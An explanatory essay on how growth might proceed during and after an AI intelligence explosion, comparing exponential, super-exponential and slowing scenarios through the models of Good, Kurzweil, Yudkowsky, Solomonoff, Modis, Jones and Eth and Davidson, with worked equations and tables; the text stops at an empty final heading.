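# Growth after an intelligence explosion: continued exponential, slowdown or another path, and how far it can be predicted

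## What an intelligence explosion is and what would be growing

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that progress in AI speeds up further progress. The idea is almost as old as the field of AI. It raises the questions of what growth would look like during and after such a period, and how much of that anyone could predict.

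The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its name. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) described people using a good enough machine to design a better one, and called what would follow an "explosion". The most cited version is a later essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965 or 1966. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them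 how to keep it under control.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on an implicit step, which is that the process repeats. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its maker at building the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It can happen in several ways, since AI systems might design better chips, speed up chip manufacturing, cut the cost of training the next model, or rewrite the software that a finished model uses to do its work.

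Good's steps don't determine how fast ability would grow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and builds a successor that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, with each later gain again half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none reaches 120. Whether the loop explodes or fizzles depends on how the gains, and the time they take, change from one round to the next. Most of the disagreement about what comes after an intelligence explosion is about these changes.

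"After an intelligence explosion" is ambiguous, so two people who disagree about what happens then may have different years in mind. It can mean after AI systems have taken over all of AI research, or after the acceleration has ended, when progress may still be very fast but its percentage rate has stopped rising. In some models these two moments are far apart, because the steep part of the curve begins at full automation. Ord finds it plausible that today's exponential growth at human speed will instead be followed by a rising growth rate as machines take over the research, then a much faster exponential once they do all of it, and eventually a bend towards a ceiling. In that case, the acceleration ends at about the time automation is complete.

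### Three quantities

They may also have different quantities in mind. AI capability is the range and difficulty of the problems AI systems can solve, and how reliably they solve them. Research efficiency is how much research AI systems get done with a given amount of computing. If a data center runs the equivalent of 1,000 automated researchers, and better algorithms let the same chips run 2,000, research efficiency has doubled, even if none of the researchers has become more capable. Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year.

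Economists who model the feedback loop often track efficiency because it is much easier to measure than intelligence. Ord says these models describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, not an *intelligence* explosion. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems that can make themselves more efficient could also work on becoming more capable. But a large gain in efficiency may not improve every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks performance on other tasks might level off even for a system with unlimited computing power.

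The gap between capability and output can be even wider. A hypothetical building firm needs 100 days of labour per house, 95 on site and 5 on design. If an AI system can design a house in seconds, and do it better than any architect, the firm can move its designers to the site and build 100 houses with the labour that used to build 95, a gain of about 5 per cent. Making the system a thousand times better at design would not increase the number of houses any further, because the site work would still need the same labour until machines could do that too. This is why the philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, directs his objections at claims about the growth of machine intelligence. He treats the economic claims separately, as weaker claims that are contentious but deserve serious consideration.

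Capability also has no agreed unit. In chess, players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and on that scale programs have improved roughly linearly. But Elo is logarithmic, with a 400-point advantage corresponding to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold per decade. Ord sees no clear reason to call one description right and the other wrong. The claim that AI capability "grows exponentially" therefore means little without a stated scale.

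### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Polynomial growth follows a power of time, such as its square, so the yearly additions get larger but shrink as a percentage of the total. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known super-exponential kind, and its curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off below a ceiling in an S-shaped curve.

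Exponential growth accelerates in the amount added each year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad, who draws this distinction, also shows that exponential growth can be slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have meant something faster. In an illustrative model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad cites, machine intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

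A single equation covers most of these shapes:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the pace at which it grows, k is a constant that sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent (Ord writes r for it), which determines how strongly A affects its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^p, so the pace stays the same if p = 0, doubles if p = 1, and quadruples if p = 2. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

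Let A start at 1. When p = 1 the solution is the exponential A = e^(kt). For every other value of p it is

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is between 0 and 1, A grows polynomially, faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential. With p = 0.5, for example, it grows with the square of time. When p is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = 1/((p − 1)k), when A becomes infinite. The table gives values of A for k = 0.1, so every column starts out growing at 10 per cent a year.

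| Year | p = 0 (linear) | p = 0.5 (quadratic) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 | no value |
| 19 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 | no value |
| 40 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 54.6 | no value | no value |

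With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes a little over 8 years and the second nearly 12. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the first ten years.

An exponent above 1 does not by itself mean that anything dramatic is near. With p = 1.01 and the same k, the quantity would take a thousand years to become infinite, and at year 40 it would be about 59, compared with 55 for the plain exponential.

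The equation is also an assumption. Economists like it because changing one number in it can produce anything from slow to explosive growth, but A's actual pace need not be proportional to a power of A. In the equation, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but other kinds of faster-than-exponential growth do not. If the pace is proportional to A × log(A), A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date. Similarly, if a measure of AI progress rose by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and that pattern continued, Ord notes that the growth would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. He calls growth that does so singular growth. Hyperbolic growth is the standard example.

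Logistic growth subtracts kA²/K from the exponential equation, which makes K a ceiling. If K is 1,000 and A is 1, the extra term reduces growth by a thousandth, too little to notice. When A reaches 500, it reduces growth by half. A similar term can slow hyperbolic growth, so a curve may rise faster than exponentially for a long time and still level off.

### What a singularity in a model means

Thorstad uses "singularity" in its popular sense, for a break in human history after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents. In mathematics, a singularity is the point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite, such as year 10 in the last column of the table. Neither kind of singularity implies the other.

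Hardly anyone who works with these models expects the infinity to happen, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. He reports that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor the public most associates with the technological singularity, preferred the A × log(A) form because he could not see how infinite knowledge would come out of a finite world. When an equation in physics yields an infinity, physicists commonly take it as a sign that the equation has left out something that takes over before that point. So t* is best read as the date before which the real process must depart from the model's curve.

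The model can still be useful. Suppose a real quantity followed the last column of the table until year 9.9 and then flattened. The equation would have been right across a hundredfold rise, and far better than an exponential, which gives 2.69 for that date. It would have failed only after year 9.9. But if "after" an intelligence explosion means after the acceleration, those are the years in question, and a singular model can't be used to predict them. Someone has to add a limit that stops the growth, and the prediction then depends mostly on which limit they add.

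A real measure could reach infinity because of the scale chosen. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between failures. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at some type of task, that average would become infinite at that point, while the percentage of tasks done correctly would only reach 100. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in the first equations turned out to result from the choice of coordinates. He gives the same warning about a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which could grow without bound even if a system still lacked abilities that the tasks never tested. Taking logarithms, by contrast, does not remove a singularity. It can turn an exponential into a straight line, as with Elo, but if a quantity passes every bound by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

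### Five answers to the question of what comes next

- AI progress continues on roughly the exponential it already follows, with automated research as the thing that keeps the old curve going.
- Growth becomes faster than exponential, because each improvement in AI raises the rate of further improvement, until some limit cuts the process off.
- The growth rate climbs to a much higher level and then holds steady there, since every trip round the feedback loop still takes some minimum time.
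- Growth slows, perhaps after a burst, as good ideas get harder to find or as work that AI cannot speed up holds back the rest.
- Nobody can say, because the outcome would depend on discoveries and decisions that people cannot foresee from this side of the explosion.

As of late 2026, the first part of Good's loop exists. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, though no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company Anthropic has recently almost doubled the pace at which it improves its models, and that the independent evaluator METR attributes most of the increase to AI. Writers disagree about whether the loop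 can sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

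## The case for a continued exponential

If the feedback loop is as weak as Naam estimates, AI progress could stay on the curve it already follows. Ray Kurzweil makes the bolder argument that advances in technology have always sped up further advances, so the curve of past progress already includes the feedback, and machines that do research would extend that curve rather than break from it. His argument is usually about growth in the computing power a dollar buys, or in a looser "rate of progress", and he treats growth in AI capability as following from these.

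### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters wrongly expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. According to his law, the methods produced by one stage of biological or technological evolution help create the next stage, so the pace of change rises exponentially. He adds that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

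No single technology sustains exponential growth for long. Kurzweil's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge, describes the history of computing as a series of S-curves, one for each "paradigm", or basic method. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, as the fifth paradigm, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but the growth of computing to continue.

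Whether a chain of S-curves makes an exponential depends on when each technology arrives and how much it improves. If each one improves a thousandfold in 20 years, then levels off just as a successor begins to do the same, the chain as a whole doubles about every two years. Growth slows if the successors arrive late or bring smaller gains, and speeds up if they arrive early, which Kurzweil thinks has happened. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this a double exponential and expects it to continue without a break when AI arrives. Because a double exponential grows faster than an exponential, "continued exponential" fits his view only loosely.

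He applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A fixed ten-year doubling gives a little under 15,000 years, and his belief that the doubling time is shrinking could explain the difference.

If the curves are this smooth, it should also be possible to predict dates from them. Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor who needed to know when the market would be ready for a product, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he describes building mathematical models of technology trends to work that out. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) lists his best-known forecasts: an AI that can do everything a human being can by 2029, and the singularity by 2045, when people who have merged with AI will have multiplied their effective intelligence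 a billionfold.

Kurzweil is unusual in also describing growth after the singularity. He expects growth rates to stay finite, and thinks the singularity will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Scientists who think a million times faster would get through a century of work in an hour. In 2001 he wrote that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. Going from his billionfold figure for 2045 to a trillion trillionfold in 2100 takes about 50 doublings in 55 years, or one every 13 months. He gave the two figures in different years, and they may not measure quite the same thing, but the pace they imply after the singularity is close to the one-year doubling he reported for computing in 2001.

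### Three schools and one contradiction

Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a different event from Good's intelligence explosion, although both are called "the singularity". Sandberg (2009) counts nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

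| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (the writer Vernor Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do |
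| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges to superintelligence |

The core claims support each other. If technology speeds up its own development, a technology that improves intelligence should do so most strongly, and the minds it produces would make the world unfamiliar. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster contradicts Vinge by claiming to foresee what smarter minds will do, and contradicts the explosion view by assuming that they will do it at the old pace. Human brains set the pace of the research behind Moore's law. Yudkowsky argues that once that research runs on transistors,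 it should progress at their speed.

Suppose chip speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then the researchers become programs that run on the chips. The first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... comes to 4, so chip speed would become infinite after four years. In the growth equation, p has gone from 1 to 2. The example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thought and that nothing except thought takes time.

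The idea comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose own version was slower and more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, took the computing power that a dollar buys to double every four years, and modelled the growth of the computer science community with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power per dollar is x, which starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and at the starting price, R = 1 buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. The constant a is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1.

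If c stays at 1, the second equation gives an ordinary exponential that never changes pace. If spending adds artificial researchers, x starts to double faster, and by the time they equal the human community in size the doubling time is down to two years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the squared term dominates, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.5 years at R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. The part of his equations he doubted most was the endless fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on one radically new technology after another. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years of the R = 0.1 case.

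Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date look the same until machines contribute to research, and they can look alike for a long time afterwards. In a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg reproduces, computers contribute to research from the beginning, in proportion to their speed, alongside a constant number of people. If the people alone would double computer speed every two years, then 20 years before speed becomes infinite, it is 0.1 per cent above the plain exponential. Ten years before, it is 3 per cent above. Two years before, it is twice the exponential, and three months before, it is twelve times. A century of smooth exponential growth, the main evidence for Kurzweil's view, is therefore weak evidence about what happens once machines do most of the research.

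### What could hold the exponent at 1

Kurzweil's best answer is that the feedback is not new. Engineers have long used each generation of computers to help design the next, and he notes in another piece for Edge that the design process is now much faster. Yet this has not led to runaway growth. One explanation is that the problems became harder about as fast as the researchers became quicker. If these two effects have offset each other for a century, they might continue to do so after machines take over the rest of the work.

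Kurzweil's own figures are evidence against the idea that harder problems exactly cancelled the gains from better tools, since the doubling time of computing fell from three years to one. Design software also sped up only part of researchers' work, and people did the rest without thinking any faster than before. Full automation would replace those people, so the past can't show whether harder problems would be enough to offset the speedup.

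Exact cancellation means p = 1. How close p has to be to 1 depends on how much growth the forecast covers, because the percentage growth rate changes in proportion to A^(p − 1). With p = 1.1, the rate doubles after a thousandfold rise in A and reaches eight times its starting value after a billionfold rise. For the rate to stay between half and double its starting value over the billionfold rise that Kurzweil expects, p has to lie between about 0.97 and 1.03.

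Ord notes that economists call an exponential that requires p to be exactly 1 a knife-edge solution, because nothing in the equation keeps p there. In work that Sandberg reviews, some economists arrived at p = 1 by requiring that knowledge never become infinite at a finite future date, which rules out p above 1, and that it never be zero at a finite past date, which rules out p below 1. Sandberg objects that an abstract model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all of time, so these requirements give no reason to expect p = 1 in practice.

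In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said he found a power above 1 hard to justify theoretically. He gave the example of networks. A common rule is that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users, but he thought that doubling the number of users made the Internet only slightly more useful to him. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the total benefit is proportional to n × log n. This is the same form as A × log(A), which still gives faster than exponential growth.

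His formal model has a similar weakness. It assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge times computing resources, and that those resources grow exponentially on their own, so knowledge grows double-exponentially. Sandberg asks why the resources should grow independently of knowledge. If better knowledge makes the economy that pays for the computers even a little richer, knowledge and resources feed each other, and the model becomes singular, with knowledge reaching infinity in finite time.

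A better reason to expect exponential growth comes from the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model Ord sets out:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers, and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential. But if their number grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β. With λ = 0.75, β = 1.5 and 4 per cent more researchers each year, that rate is 2 per cent a year. If technology grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than new researchers can make up for, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth picks up. The exponential doesn't depend on particular values of λ or β within these ranges, because it comes from an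 input that itself grows exponentially. Jones suggested that in the real world this input was population.

If AI systems do the research with efficiency A, the amount of research labour becomes the stock of computing C multiplied by A, and the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, growth is exponential only if λ and β are equal, which is the knife-edge again. But if C grows at a steady rate m, and β is larger than λ, the growth rate of A settles at λm/(β − λ). With the same values for λ and β as before, research efficiency ends up growing as fast as the stock of computing.

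That is a stable exponential with fully automated research, and it seems to me the most defensible version of the view.

The case for a continued exponential requires that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to keep β above λ, and that the supply of chips grow exponentially for reasons outside the loop. The second condition may not last, since AI systems that earn money or design factories would affect the supply of chips. Sandberg's question about Kurzweil's resources would apply here too. A minimum time for each trip round the loop could also limit growth to an exponential, though probably a much faster one than today's.

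### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil's second body of evidence is a plot of major turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he shows the gaps between them shrinking steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the data, objects that the points fit an S-curve as well. His paper *The Singularity Myth* (2006) reports that everything in the graphs of Kurzweil's first chapter comes from two of Modis's own articles.

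The main study, Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combines 13 lists of major events, containing 302 dates, into 28 standard milestones from the big bang to the Internet. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so a gap half as long means a jump in complexity twice as large. He then fits two curves to the jumps, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of a logistic.

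The logistic fitted somewhat better. Its chi-square, a measure of the mismatch between curve and data, was 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom, against 28.3 with 25 for the exponential. A chi-square close to the number of degrees of freedom is normally acceptable, so neither curve fails. The logistic put the fastest growth in complexity at around 1990. The two forecasts for the milestones after the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, are very different:

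| Milestone after the Internet | Years since the previous one, exponential fit | Years since the previous one, logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 | 38 |
| Second | 6.3 | 45 |
| Third | 3.0 | 69 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 124 |
| Fifth | 0.7 | 245 |

In this contest, "exponential" means that the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially with the number of the milestone, which is not exponential growth in calendar time. Each gap is a little under half the one before, so all the gaps after 1995 add up to about 25 years, and infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020, which is a singularity. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* likewise argues that a hyperbola fits Kurzweil's milestone curve best. Kurzweil's own claim, that the gaps halve every decade, also implies several milestones since 1995, but it has no such end date.

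In an update written twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. The logistic fit put the next one at about 2033. These forecasts are hard to test because people disagree about what counts as a milestone. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses a new list of 14 human milestones, from the control of fire to AI, big data and social media, which he dates to 2023. That is ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the first exponential one.

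The new fit has the same bell shape and puts the following milestone at about 2050. Modis reports an R² of 0.980, a measure of how closely the fitted values track the data, but gives no exponential fit for comparison. In 2006 he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on R², since a curve can have a high R² and still fit badly. The larger problem is that the peak comes after the last data point in both this fit and the 2002 one, so the decline is an extrapolation. The new fit uses 13 jumps in complexity and puts the maximum at position 13.71, while the 2002 fit used 27 and put it at 27.89. The peak has also moved, from about 1990 to somewhere between the Internet and AI.

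Modis calls his milestone method a heuristic, and in 2006 he wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously. Some of the milestone lists were not independent, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. Sandberg adds that recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic to people who live close to them, so milestones would cluster near the present even if the true pace were constant. The same weakness undermines Kurzweil's curve, which uses the same lists.

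In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also argues, without relying on milestones, that all natural growth follows S-curves and that a chain of S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that limits exist but expects growth to reach them long after the singularity, so the two disagree about how high the limits are. For computing, Modis puts the limit below 10^25 operations per second, while Kurzweil forecasts 10^50 and beyond.

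Modis gets his figure from the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive. In cases such as American oil production and world population, he finds the knee at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling, so he allows at most another hundredfold growth after it. But he also shows that an exponential has no real knee and that the apparent one moves with the scale of the graph, so it can't be used to estimate the height of a ceiling. His table of deviations is more useful. An S-curve at 10 per cent of its ceiling differs from a pure exponential by only 11 per cent, and the difference is smaller lower down. A growth curve that has not begun to bend could therefore have a ceiling twenty times higher than today's level, or one 10^25 times higher.

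## The case for growth faster than exponential

If the limit on growth is far off, growth could speed up for a long time before it slows. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the growth rate of AI capability, or at least of research efficiency, would keep rising until some limit stopped it. Whether the rate keeps rising depends on how much AI systems improve by applying their abilities to AI research.

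### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and sustains itself if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 without the delayed ones, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second.

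Yudkowsky uses the factor to describe three positions on AI. If it is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI raises the growth rate gradually, and the world economy absorbs it as it has absorbed other inventions. If it is far above 1 and the delays are short, a system that begins to improve itself soon far exceeds human ability. But growth is only exponential if the factor and the delays stay constant. It is faster than exponential if the factor rises or the delays get shorter, and an AI system that uses its gains to think faster and improve its algorithms could do both.

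One argument that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out is that many problems get exponentially harder. A chess program has to multiply its computing power to look one move further ahead, so exponential growth in computing power produces only a steady gain in Elo points. If AI research were like this, each round of reinvestment would add less than the one before. Yudkowsky replies that software improves too. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,700, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

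Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Natural selection acted on minds from outside and without foresight, and still produced steady returns. A mind improving itself would get better at making improvements, so Yudkowsky expects its intelligence to grow faster and faster. The evidence is suggestive at best. He thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns, and that the difficulty of evolving a mind almost certainly follows a different curve from the difficulty of engineering one.

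He is more persuasive on whether Moore's law would keep its old pace once machines do the research. When he asked Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that the problems might get harder as fast as the machines got better at solving them. But it would be odd if engineers who think a million times as fast as people still needed 18 months for the next generation of chips. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976, when he warned that a statistical regularity can break down once the behaviour behind it changes.

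That is a good reason to doubt the old curve, but it doesn't show what the new one would look like. Yudkowsky admits that his model gives only vague qualitative predictions. He proposed that people on all sides write their return curves as equations and test them against history.

### From the production of ideas to the growth exponent

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) presents a toy model of a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms alone while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

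Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The break-even point is twice as many papers per doubling, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

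The general version uses Jones's equation for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is research efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some effort is duplicated. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate to about 71 per cent of its previous value, because ideas get harder to find.

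Once AI systems do all the research, L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential exactly when λ is larger than β.

The ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, expresses the same condition in measurable form. In Jones's model, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, so is p.

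If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and p = 1.1. A doubling of efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, which multiplies the pace by 1.52, but it also makes the next percentage gain 1.41 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7 per cent, and each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, all the later ones, however many, fit into the following 14 months.

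| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until A is infinite, in first doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 111% | never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 100% | never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 15 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 89% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 76% | 4 |

Two of the rows have the same r but different speeds, because r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on how much effort the researchers duplicate.

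When r is only a little above 1, the acceleration is hard to see at first. In the example with p = 1.1, a 32-fold gain takes 4.4 months, compared with 5 under steady exponential growth. A thousandfold gain takes 7.5 months instead of 10, and a millionfold gain takes 11 instead of 20.

The substitution L = C × A also assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption by leaving a share of the tasks to people, where extra work on one task can't easily make up for too little on another. Running more copies of the same system then helps less and less, because the tasks left to people slow the research. The systems also have to become more capable, so that they can take over more of those tasks.

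### How large the returns are

We can't determine the exponent p from the curve of past progress alone. Kendiukhov (2020) notes in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that any exponent after the handover to machines fits the exponential growth before it, since we can always choose the constant to match. To estimate p from data on human research, we have to know how progress responded to research effort.

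Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth of the effort put into it, usually measured by the number of researchers. Most of their figures come from the research group Epoch.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a class of logic problems | 3.5 |
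| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. They add that Epoch's preliminary work puts the figure for language models at least as high. Even the image recognition figure is based on the computing needed to train a system, while the feedback model is about the computing needed to run one.

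They then adjust for what these figures omit. Methods that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, and this might raise r by a factor of up to two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly leave out, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4.

Eth and Davidson then halve their guess, because all the data come from years when researchers had more and more computing power. Each new scale of hardware may have brought a fresh supply of easy discoveries, which would run out if the hardware stayed fixed. The new range, about 0.5 to 2, includes values on both sides of the threshold. The adjustments are judgements, and the halving alone would lower the 1.4 for image recognition to 0.7.

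Whatever the value of r, they expect software progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, and to be much faster than today's once AI can do all of it. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, or millions within a few years. They estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months as of early 2025, and guess that automation could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

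If the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a 32-fold gain in about 300 days. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even as it slows. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model reaches infinity in under three months. Both cases leave out duplicated effort, which would make the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual.

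### How far the acceleration would go

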